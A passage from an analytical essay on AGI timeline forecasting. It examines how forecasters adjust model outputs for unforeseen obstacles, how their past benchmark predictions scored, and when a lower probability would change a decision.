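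He had several reasons to distrust that trend. METR tended to time more skilled people on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. The way METR fits its curve can sometimes give an AI system a shorter time horizon when it gets better at some tasks. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. Longer tasks also cost more to build and time, so he worried that METR would largely stop measuring horizons by 2027.

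Kokotajlo moved every milestone back by a year. His median went from 2029 to 2030 for the automated coder, and from 2030 to 2031 for an AI that matches the best human researcher. He also widened the distribution at both ends, giving about a 9 percent chance of dramatic developments by the end of 2026 and a 6 percent chance of no AGI by 2050.

For the end of 2026, Kokotajlo's widening of the distribution raised the probability more than the extra year lowered it, so his probability was higher than the model's. For 2029, his probability was lower than the model's.

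The extra year was also small compared with the effect of one choice inside the model. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating trend in the time horizon with an exponential one and kept his other settings, the model's date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the date was 2030.

New evidence soon moved his forecast further than the adjustment had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. This was a revision over time rather than an adjustment to a model's output on a given day.

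### Why Kokotajlo moved one month earlier

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to extrapolating the time horizon. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Coding uplift is the forecasters' favourite because they find it easier to say what uplift an automated coder would provide.

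A simple version of the uplift method uses three numbers, for which Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. The uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

The three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident in the model. He then moved the model's date one month earlier, based on how actual events compared with *AI 2027*. He judged that progress was running at about 75 percent of the scenario's speed, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027.

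One month is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. Using that doubling time in the simple calculation brings the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo's lower limit for present uplift, based on a METR study, is 1.04. Using that limit with his other two estimates delays the date to spring 2030.

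The agreement between the three methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each method sets the amount of effective compute that the automated coder requires, but all three then use the same projections of computing power, staff and research speed. An error in those projections would affect all three, just as a shared error affected the six particle physics measurements that agreed before 1973. The forecasters also acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen settings that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

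Lifland writes on the AI Futures Project's website that, apart from their different model settings, the biggest difference between his forecast and Kokotajlo's is probably intuition. Kokotajlo feels that recent progress in coding agents suggests an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels it suggests a later date. In August 2026 Lifland again adjusted his date for the automated coder to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages, and again made his forecast for the later stages faster than the model's.

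### Halstead's cut in probability

Their co-author Brendan Halstead published his first adjusted forecast in the same August update. Unlike the other two, he stated the change as probabilities for fixed dates. The model gave the automated coder a 70 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60 and 80 percent.

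Some of the factors he listed pointed towards earlier dates. Preliminary tests suggested that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts at choosing research directions on tasks with checkable answers. He also expected more investment in computing power than the model assumed. Other factors pointed towards later dates. Progress might come to depend on making AI systems trustworthy, which could be slower than making them capable. He also thought "other unknown unknowns" should make the median later.

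Halstead did not use a formula, but a 20 percent weight on a fallback reproduces both of his figures if the fallback gives the automated coder a 20 percent chance by 2030 and a 40 percent chance by 2035. A delay of a few years does not fit. For example, a 50 percent chance of a five-year delay would lower the 2035 figure from 90 to 80 percent, but also cut the 2030 figure from 70 to 35 percent. So his adjustment looks more like doubt about the whole model than fear of a temporary setback.

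He did use explicit rules for the time between the automated coder and expert-level AI. He first capped the length of this stage in each simulation, choosing the cap at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. The cap stands in for the automation of chip production, which the model leaves out, and it halves the chance that this stage takes more than five years.

He then allowed for unknown sequential steps by giving each simulation a 25 percent chance of having to take at least six months for the transition to expert-level AI. If the model gave a 20 percent chance of a shorter transition, this rule would reduce it to 15 percent. The rule leaves longer transitions unchanged, since he thought unknown steps would mostly affect the fastest ones. The project had recently found one such step, the time needed to retrain AI systems with improved software, which its earlier model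 had ignored.

### The adjustments compared

The table lists medians unless it says otherwise.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Before | After | Kind of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett, May 2023 | Transformative AI | 2038 or earlier, without major delays | 2045 | Known delays and model error together |
| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 | Mainly unknown unknowns |
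| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | Unknown mistakes and data shortages |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 | Heavier late tail |
| Lifland, January 2026 | Expert-level AI | About mid-2036 | January 2035 | Known omissions that speed up progress |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated coder | 2029 | 2030 | Caution, with both tails widened |
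| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | Model's median | One month earlier | Comparison with *AI 2027* |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% | Overconfidence and unknown unknowns |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder by January 2035 | Nearly 90% | 80% | Overconfidence and unknown unknowns |

The numbers in the last three rows are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for regulation or a deliberate slowdown. The project adopted this condition in August 2026.

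The adjustments moved medians later by anywhere from one year to more than six, but the changes in probability were more similar. Halstead lowered both of his figures by 10 points, and Barnett lowered his probability for May 2038 by at least 10. Lifland published his adjusted median and 10th percentile (mid-2027) for the automated coder. A lognormal curve through those two points gives a probability of about 40 percent by late 2030, compared with 50 percent in the model. Three forecasters, two of whom work together, are too few to establish 10 points as a standard adjustment. Their adjustments also covered different factors, and only Barnett's included regulation.

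Over longer periods, the forecasters' changes of mind have been much larger than their adjustments. In 2021, Lifland's median for AGI was 2060, which allowed for the possibility that people who work on AI safety are biased towards early dates. His median moved to about 2050 by July 2022 and 2031 by April 2025, then later again to 2035 by November 2025. Kokotajlo's median went from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, then to December 2030 in January 2026.

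### Evidence since August 2026

The project does not appear to have published a newer forecast by late November 2026, but new evidence has emerged on both sides. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

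If a forecaster had assumed a constant pace and expected a milestone in four years, a lasting doubling of the pace would bring it forward by two years. The AI Futures model already includes some acceleration, so its dates would change by less. According to Zvi, many people moved their forecasts earlier after the report, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. The surprise raised their probability of AGI by a given year.

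In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues for later dates. He compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend had predicted. He attributes the gap to benchmark tasks being tidier than most real work, because a computer has to be able to score them as a success or a failure.

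Both findings can be true, since METR's estimate draws on benchmark scores and Naam's comparison uses work inside companies. A forecaster persuaded by Naam should add the gap between benchmarks and real work to her model as a known obstacle. If she had already lowered her probability because the benchmarks might be misleading in some way she couldn't name, she should then reduce that allowance.

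## Have cautious forecasts been more accurate?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI by a target year, but many shorter-range predictions about AI have already come true or failed. Their results give some idea of whether people who expected slow progress were more accurate than people who expected fast progress.

### Scoring a probability

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

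Suppose events of some kind happen 90 percent of the time. A forecaster who reports 90 percent for each has an average penalty of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.09. A more cautious forecaster who reports 60 percent averages 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.36, or 0.18, twice as much. If the events happen only 60 percent of the time, the cautious forecaster does better.

| Reported probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average if the true chance is 90% | Average if the true chance is 60% |
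|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

If the true chance is *q* and the reported probability is *p*, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². No forecaster can avoid the first part. The second part depends only on the distance between the report and the true chance, so lowering a forecast from 90 percent to 60 percent reduces the expected penalty if the true chance is below 75 percent and increases it if the true chance is higher.

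Small adjustments are very hard to test this way. If the 70 percent chance that Halstead's model gave for the automated coder by January 2030 was correct, his cut to 60 percent worsens his score by only 0.01 on average. On any one question, such a cut worsens the score by 0.07 or improves it by 0.13, depending on the outcome. It would take about 340 unrelated questions for the average loss to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports average scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model in its sample, a gap only twice as large as the average loss from Halstead's cut.

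Many AI forecasts predict a number, such as a test score. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about half of the results should be above their median forecasts, and only about one in twenty should be above their 95th percentiles.

### Early misses on MATH

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on several benchmarks by each June from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of math contest problems on which the best system then scored 6.9 percent. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected 12.7 percent by June 2022. The actual best score was 50.3 percent, far into the upper tail of their distribution (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). Lifland's published forecast for the same date was also much too low.

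The record came from a single system, Minerva, which its developers announced on the day of the deadline. It raised the best score from about 7 percent to 50 percent. If they had announced it a day later, the best score at the deadline would still have been about 7 percent, and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high.

Forecasters did better in the next round. In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own predictions for MATH and for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level. The results in June 2023 were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus also made predictions in July 2022, which were similar to his and which he rated slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were still far too low on MMLU, with a median forecast of about 72.5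 percent.

The Metaculus crowd eventually overestimated AI performance on the MATH dataset. Its median forecast for 2023 in *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3 percent, and even its lower quartile, 70.7 percent, was above the result. But the paper that set the record also described a technique that improved accuracy by about another 10 percent. That improvement did not count because the technique used training data that the rules excluded. If it had counted, the crowd's median would have been slightly too low.

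### Tournaments and panels

Also in 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on various subjects took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY, one of the benchmarks, tests understanding of long texts.

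| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat the olympiad result as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts, who gave it a probability of 8.6 percent, get 0.84. An uninformed guess of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. Halving the experts' probability to allow for unforeseen obstacles would have worsened their score to 0.92.

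The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Lower expectations of technology made the superforecasters more accurate than the experts on these two questions, but less accurate about AI. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

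LEAP, the institute's expert panel, made a similar mistake about AI three years later. In November and December 2025, it forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

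A reader's comment on that article makes the jump look smaller. The test set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier systems had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, so the score is a noisy measure of how fast AI is improving. The panel's forecast was still much too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that, over the nine months to spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters on the panel raised their expectations of AI's impact.

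### Todd's comparison over 18 months

Todd (2026) makes the broadest recent comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In October 2026 he checked his predictions and those of several other groups. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

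Some of the forecasts he compared came from LEAP, which he had joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Other forecasters | Todd | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Mostly lower than Todd | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | On average well below Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
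| METR's 80 percent time horizon | Mostly 3 hours by end of 2026 | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Mostly 4% by end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | No figure for these two alone | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's figure for LiveCodeBench Pro is higher than the institute's 33 percent, perhaps because it covers a different set of problems. Both figures are well above what forecasters expected.

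Three of Todd's formal forecasts were within his stated ranges, and the two that missed both predicted much slower progress than occurred. He may have been too optimistic about revenue, for which his median forecast was $225 billion across all the frontier AI companies by the end of 2026.

Mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd thinks the solution is probably right but says that formal validation could take years. He had given such a result a 7 percent chance by December 2027. If the proof is correct, that forecast will have a Brier score of 0.86. Eric Schmidt, a former head of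 Google, was one of the few people to predict such a result, in July 2025. Marcus, who prefers conservative dates for AGI, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd attributes his early errors partly to being unable to tell, in early 2025, whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He therefore often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. This was close to giving each trend a weight of 50 percent, with the slower trend as the fallback, so it was in effect a conservative adjustment. Progress stayed on the fast trend, so the adjustment made his forecasts worse. He says they improved after he stopped doing this at the end of 2025.

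His other mistake was to add a fixed amount each year when he should have multiplied. If a benchmark score rises from 2 to 4 percent in a year, a forecaster who adds 2 points a year expects 10 percent after three more years, while one who doubles the score each year expects 32 percent. An error like this makes a forecast look cautious, but it has nothing to do with unforeseen obstacles.

Todd's comparison covers one period of fast progress, and most of the measures depend on the same trend. If that trend had slowed in mid-2025, forecasters would probably have been too high on nearly all of them. The many misses are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated misses would be. The comparison is also mostly between cautious people and bolder people, who differ in many other ways. Todd's halfway numbers are a better test of the adjustment itself, because he describes what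 he would have predicted without it.

### Forecasters who expected AGI soon

A different group predicted benchmark results well. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly recruited through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, predicted the state of AI at the end of that year. Half of them expected HLMI, the AI Impacts milestone of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

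| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
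| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Revenue surprised them most. The starting figure they had seen was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even if they had tripled the correct figure, which was at the high end of the growth many of them assumed, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

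Epoch AI also split the group by when its members expected HLMI. Those who expected it by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores for the year ahead. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The same people also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were: 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as answering 50 percent every time. Cutting each probability by 10 points, the size of Halstead's adjustment, would have worsened the average to 0.36, while adding 10 points would have improved it to 0.17. Three questions with the same answer cannot show that AI forecasters should generally go higher,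 but they do show how much a routine cut can reduce accuracy when the forecast events happen.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Early Metaculus forecasts for FrontierMath were too high. An early copy of Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) shows 15 forecasters with a median of 65.7 percent and a middle half from 52 to 78.5 percent. Epoch AI gives the result as 40.7 percent. A large reduction would have made these forecasts more accurate, even though LEAP's forecasts for the same benchmark in the following year were far too low.

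Older evidence was mixed too. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers 111 questions commissioned in 2019 by the funder Open Philanthropy, about dates from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Prieto also cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. So the pattern of underestimates is clearest in forecasts made since 2021. A forecaster who had studied the record before then would have found a slight reason to lower her probabilities.

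Progress has also been slower than *AI 2027* forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By August 2026 its estimate was 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. The stretch factor used in earlier sections is one divided by this pace. At 65 percent, everything takes 1.54 times as long as in the scenario, so an event due after two years happens after a little more than three. At 90 percent, the factor is 1.11.

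The rise from 65 percent does not necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the AI Futures Project dropped some old predictions from the later grading. The scenario was wrong about AI's starting point as well as its pace. It assumed that AI was already speeding up programmers considerably in early 2025, but a later METR study suggested otherwise, and the project now thinks the speed-up reached that level only in late 2025.

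*AI 2027* underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow. According to Todd, it forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. He still considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. He also notes that it described the course of events its authors thought most likely. Their median dates were later, so progress slower than the scenario does not show that those medians were too early.

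Confident public predictions have a worse record. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks 12 of them and had graded five by August 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win an olympiad gold medal by 2025 had come true. It graded the other four as failures. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Amodei that it would write 90 percent of code by then. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

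Treated as certainties, these five predictions have an average Brier score of 0.8. Lowering each probability to 50 percent would have reduced the average to 0.25, and lowering each to 20 percent would have reduced it to 0.16. But the AI Forecast Ledger selects the most prominent predictions, and the people who made them may not have felt certain.

The website's four misses out of five seem to conflict with Todd's view that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Much of the difference comes from the grading, because a pass-or-fail test counts a prediction that comes true six months late as wrong, while Todd gives credit for being close. His rule of thumb is that whatever leaders said would happen in six months has taken six to eighteen, or one to three times as long, so someone who took their dates at face value would often have been too early.

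### Was Lifland's 2025 adjustment right?

In April 2025, Lifland moved his model's date for the superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030. He later wrote that he was glad he had, because 2030 now looked more accurate. This is the clearest claim by a forecaster that allowing for unforeseen problems improved an AI forecast.

Lifland compared the two dates with what he came to believe after his group built a new model in December 2025, not with an outcome, since the superhuman coder has not arrived. His group found a bug and an unnoticed assumption in the old model, both of which had made its dates too early, so he was right that it had hidden flaws and right about which way they shifted the date.

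It is much less clear whether he moved the date by the right amount. Largely the same people built the new model, which relied on many of their intuitive estimates and might have its own flaws. Its forecasts also soon changed. In April 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their median dates for the automated coder, a slightly easier milestone, earlier by about a year and a half.

Even after that change, Lifland and Kokotajlo would judge the 2025 adjustment differently. Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2032 in December 2025, so the change moves it to around the start of 2031, and the superhuman coder should come later still. On that forecast, 2030 was closer than December 2028 but still too early, and the adjustment should have been larger. Kokotajlo expects the automated coder in mid-2028, so on his forecast the original date of December 2028 looks about right for the superhuman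 coder and the adjustment looks like a mistake.

The arrival of a superhuman coder would provide better evidence. If "2030" means the middle of the year, the halfway point between the two dates is around September 2029. An arrival before then would be closer to the unadjusted date, and a later one would be closer to the adjusted date. A single arrival would still be weak evidence on whether allowing for unknown unknowns is a good general policy, since the adjusted date could be closer by luck.

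Lifland's earlier record shows why one success should not count for much. His forecasts for the MATH benchmark in 2022 were too low, and he raised his estimates of AI progress as a result. By 2025, he had also found that his model had overestimated AI progress on a job.

### What benchmark results can test

How well a benchmark can test an adjustment depends on where the forecaster expects obstacles. Three hypothetical forecasters start from the invented model in the section on calculating allowances. The first uses it unchanged. The second multiplies every waiting time by 1.5. The third expects AI to keep passing tests on schedule, but sees a 40 percent chance that some problem will then delay AGI by five years.

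Suppose the first and third forecasters give AI an 80 percent chance of mastering a certain benchmark by the end of 2028, and the second gives it 50 percent. If an observer who trusts all three equally sees AI master it in time, then by Bayes' theorem her weight on the second forecaster falls from 33 to 24 percent, and her weights on the other two rise to 38 percent each. She has learned nothing about which of those two is right, even though their probabilities for AGI by the start of 2035 are 72 and 54 percent.

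Todd's results and LEAP's misses therefore count against forecasters who expected AI to improve slowly across the board, but they are very little evidence against those who expect a late obstacle. Epoch AI makes a similar point about Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take several decades. They disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI, so rising scores need not surprise either of them.

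Reliability is a plausible late obstacle. A system that succeeds at 80 percent of tasks will complete ten in a row only 11 percent of the time, if its failures are unrelated. At 99 percent, it will complete all ten 90 percent of the time. The improvement from 80 to 99 percent matters greatly for long projects, even though it looks like a small final step on a chart of test scores, and nobody knows how long it will take. Another plausible late obstacle is the gap Naam described between tidy benchmark tasks and real work. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench gives AI systems clear feedback on separate problems, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

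Slow adoption by businesses would delay milestones defined by economic effects, such as Barnett's transformative AI, but not AGI as defined here. AI revenue grew faster than nearly everyone expected, but as Todd and most other forecasters predicted, AI has not had large effects on GDP or employment.

Some suspected late obstacles can be checked early. Todd had thought there might be a big gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having new mathematical ideas. If the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, that gap was smaller than he thought, and a forecaster who had lowered her probability of AGI because of the gap should reverse part of the reduction. She should reverse only part of it because mathematicians can check a proof much more easily than most people can check a business plan or a scientific theory.

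Accuracy on short-run questions has also told us little about whose long-run forecasts are right. Among participants in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and estimates of long-run risks to humanity.

Some forecasts of AGI itself can soon be scored. Anthropic has predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts at about 6 percent under a more precise definition. If it does not arrive, a forecast of 6 percent will score 0.004 and a forecast of 20 percent would score 0.04. Both are good scores, so the result would barely distinguish the two forecasts. The 2022 tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts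 9 percent. The experts will score worse by only 0.008 if he does not, while the superforecasters will score worse by 0.15 if he does.

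## Does the adjustment make a forecast more useful?

Nobody can yet show that lowering the probability of AGI by a fixed year to allow for unforeseen obstacles makes the forecast more accurate. It is easier to work out when the lower probability would change a decision, and often it would not.

### When a lower probability changes a decision

Weather forecasting has a simple rule for when to act on a forecast, which *Predictability and economic value* illustrates with ice on a road. Precautions cost *C* whether or not ice forms. Without them, the loss is *L* if ice forms and zero otherwise. If ice has probability *p*, the average loss without precautions is *pL*, so precautions are worth taking when *pL* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

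For AGI, *L* is the loss that preparing would avoid, which may be much smaller than the total harm. In the invented model from the section on calculating allowances, giving the fallback a 25 percent weight lowered the probability of AGI by the start of 2035 from 72 to 56 percent. Suppose preparing would avoid a loss of 10.

| Cost of preparing | *C*/*L* | Average loss avoided at 72% | Average loss avoided at 56% | Decision |
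|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 5.6 | Prepare on either forecast |
| 6 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 5.6 | Prepare at 72%, not at 56% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 5.6 | Don't prepare on either forecast |

The adjustment matters only to people whose *C*/*L* lies between 0.56 and 0.72. Suppose *C* is 6 and *L* is 10, a ratio of 0.6. If the true chance is 72 percent, people who act on the 56 percent figure save 6 but lose 7.2 on average, which leaves them 1.2 worse off. If the true chance is 56 percent, people who act on the 72 percent figure end up 0.4 worse off on average. At a ratio of 0.1, both figures lead to the same decision, so using the wrong one makes no difference.

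The adjustment makes no difference to an emergency planner, but it can matter a lot for slow projects. Toby Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact, and that transformative AI has a one in five chance of arriving within that time. A book therefore keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. In the invented model, a project that is useful only if AGI has not arrived by 2035 keeps 28 percent of its value before the adjustment and 44 percent after it, an increase of more than half.

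Too low a probability discourages emergency planning and too high a probability discourages long projects, so a forecaster can't make the number safe for everyone by moving it in a cautious direction. People use "conservative" in two senses partly because they want to avoid different mistakes. Anyone who wants a margin of safety can prepare at a probability lower than *C*/*L* instead of changing the forecast.

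### Preparing for early AGI on a cautious forecast

Multiplying every waiting time in the invented model by 1.5 lowered the probability of AGI by the start of 2030 from 26 to 13 percent. Suppose an emergency plan costs $50 million and would avoid $1 billion of damage if AGI came by then. Its *C*/*L* is 0.05, so it is worth having on either forecast. If the plan would avoid only $200 million of damage, *C*/*L* rises to 0.25, and the plan is worth having at 26 percent but not at 13. An official may learn more from estimating how much damage the plan would avoid than from trying to settle the probability.

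*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies similar reasoning without giving a number. It describes AGI before the end of this decade as plausible, mainly because forecasts vary so widely and technology is hard to forecast. It recommends that developers have an "anytime" approach to safety, with measures they can apply whenever necessary, alongside research that may take many years to produce results.

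The cost-loss rule treats preparing as a single decision, but people can wait and decide again with better information. The risk of waiting is that AGI may come first. In the invented model, even after the fallback adjustment, an official who waits until January 2032 to start preparing has a 39 percent chance of starting after AGI has arrived. Sarma and colleagues also point out that governments can respond to job losses as they appear only if they have already created the retraining programmes and benefit systems, which takes years of legislative and administrative work.

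They also give the case against preparing too much. Regulation may burden small companies more than large ones, hinder defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. These costs all belong in *C*, but are easy to leave out because they are spread thinly and appear late. Sarma and colleagues also warn that comparing the cost of preparing with a possible catastrophe can justify almost any level of spending. If *L* is $100 trillion, a 1 percent chance of AGI appears to justify spending $1 trillion.

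One safeguard is to apply the rule to each additional measure separately. If a second $50 million would avoid only another $100 million of damage, spending it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 50 percent, however large the total possible loss.

### Readers who adjust again

Suppose a forecaster publishes a 72 percent chance of AGI by 2035. An analyst thinks forecasters tend to forget unforeseen obstacles, so she multiplies the figure by 0.8 and reports 58 percent. An official reads her report, multiplies by 0.8 again for the same reason, and passes on 46 percent. The minister's adviser does the same and tells the minister 37 percent.

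Each of the three thought the probability should be reduced by a fifth, but together they have cut it almost in half. Multiplying by 0.8 three times is the same as giving a 49 percent weight to a scenario in which AGI never arrives, and perhaps none of them believes that scenario is so likely. If the minister's *C*/*L* is 0.5, there would still have been a case for preparing after one reduction, but there is none after three.

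Three reductions would be right if each reader had a different reason, such as war, regulation or errors in the model. The minister cannot tell from the 37 percent figure whether their reasons differed, or whether the forecaster had made a reduction before publishing 72 percent.

Opinions can count twice in a similar way. Suppose one forecaster publishes 60 percent. A second would say 20 percent on her own evidence, but out of respect for the first she publishes the average, 40 percent. A third person who averages the two published figures gets 50 percent, even though the two independent opinions average 40. To try to prevent such "deference cascades," a forecaster who debated timelines with Ord usually states probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to others.

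The remedy for both problems is to publish the model output, the adjustment and the reason for it separately. For the invented model, the forecaster could write:

| Part of the forecast | AGI by the start of 2035 |
|---|---|
| Model output | 72% |
| Adjustment | 25% weight on a fallback with a hazard rate of 1% a year |
| Reason for the adjustment | The trend in test scores may not lead to AGI |
| Not included | War and regulation |
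| All-things-considered forecast | 56% |

A reader who would give the fallback a weight of 40 percent can now calculate her own figure, 46 percent. If she mainly worries about regulation, she knows that the forecaster has not yet allowed for it. The official and the adviser can see that the figure already includes an allowance for model error, so they need to change it only if they disagree with the size of that allowance or have another reason.

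In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts, Halstead published the model's probabilities, his own lower ones, and his reasons for the difference, but he made a single cut for all the reasons together. A reader who rejects one reason therefore can't tell how much of the cut to undo. Giving a separate figure for each reason would solve this, although many of the figures would be guesses.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

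The AI Futures Project went further by removing regulation and other deliberate slowdowns from its forecasts. Since August 2026 it has forecast what will happen if AI develops "as fast as is technically feasible". Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but the authors had not thought much about them, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. Readers of the earlier figures therefore could not know whether to subtract anything for regulation.

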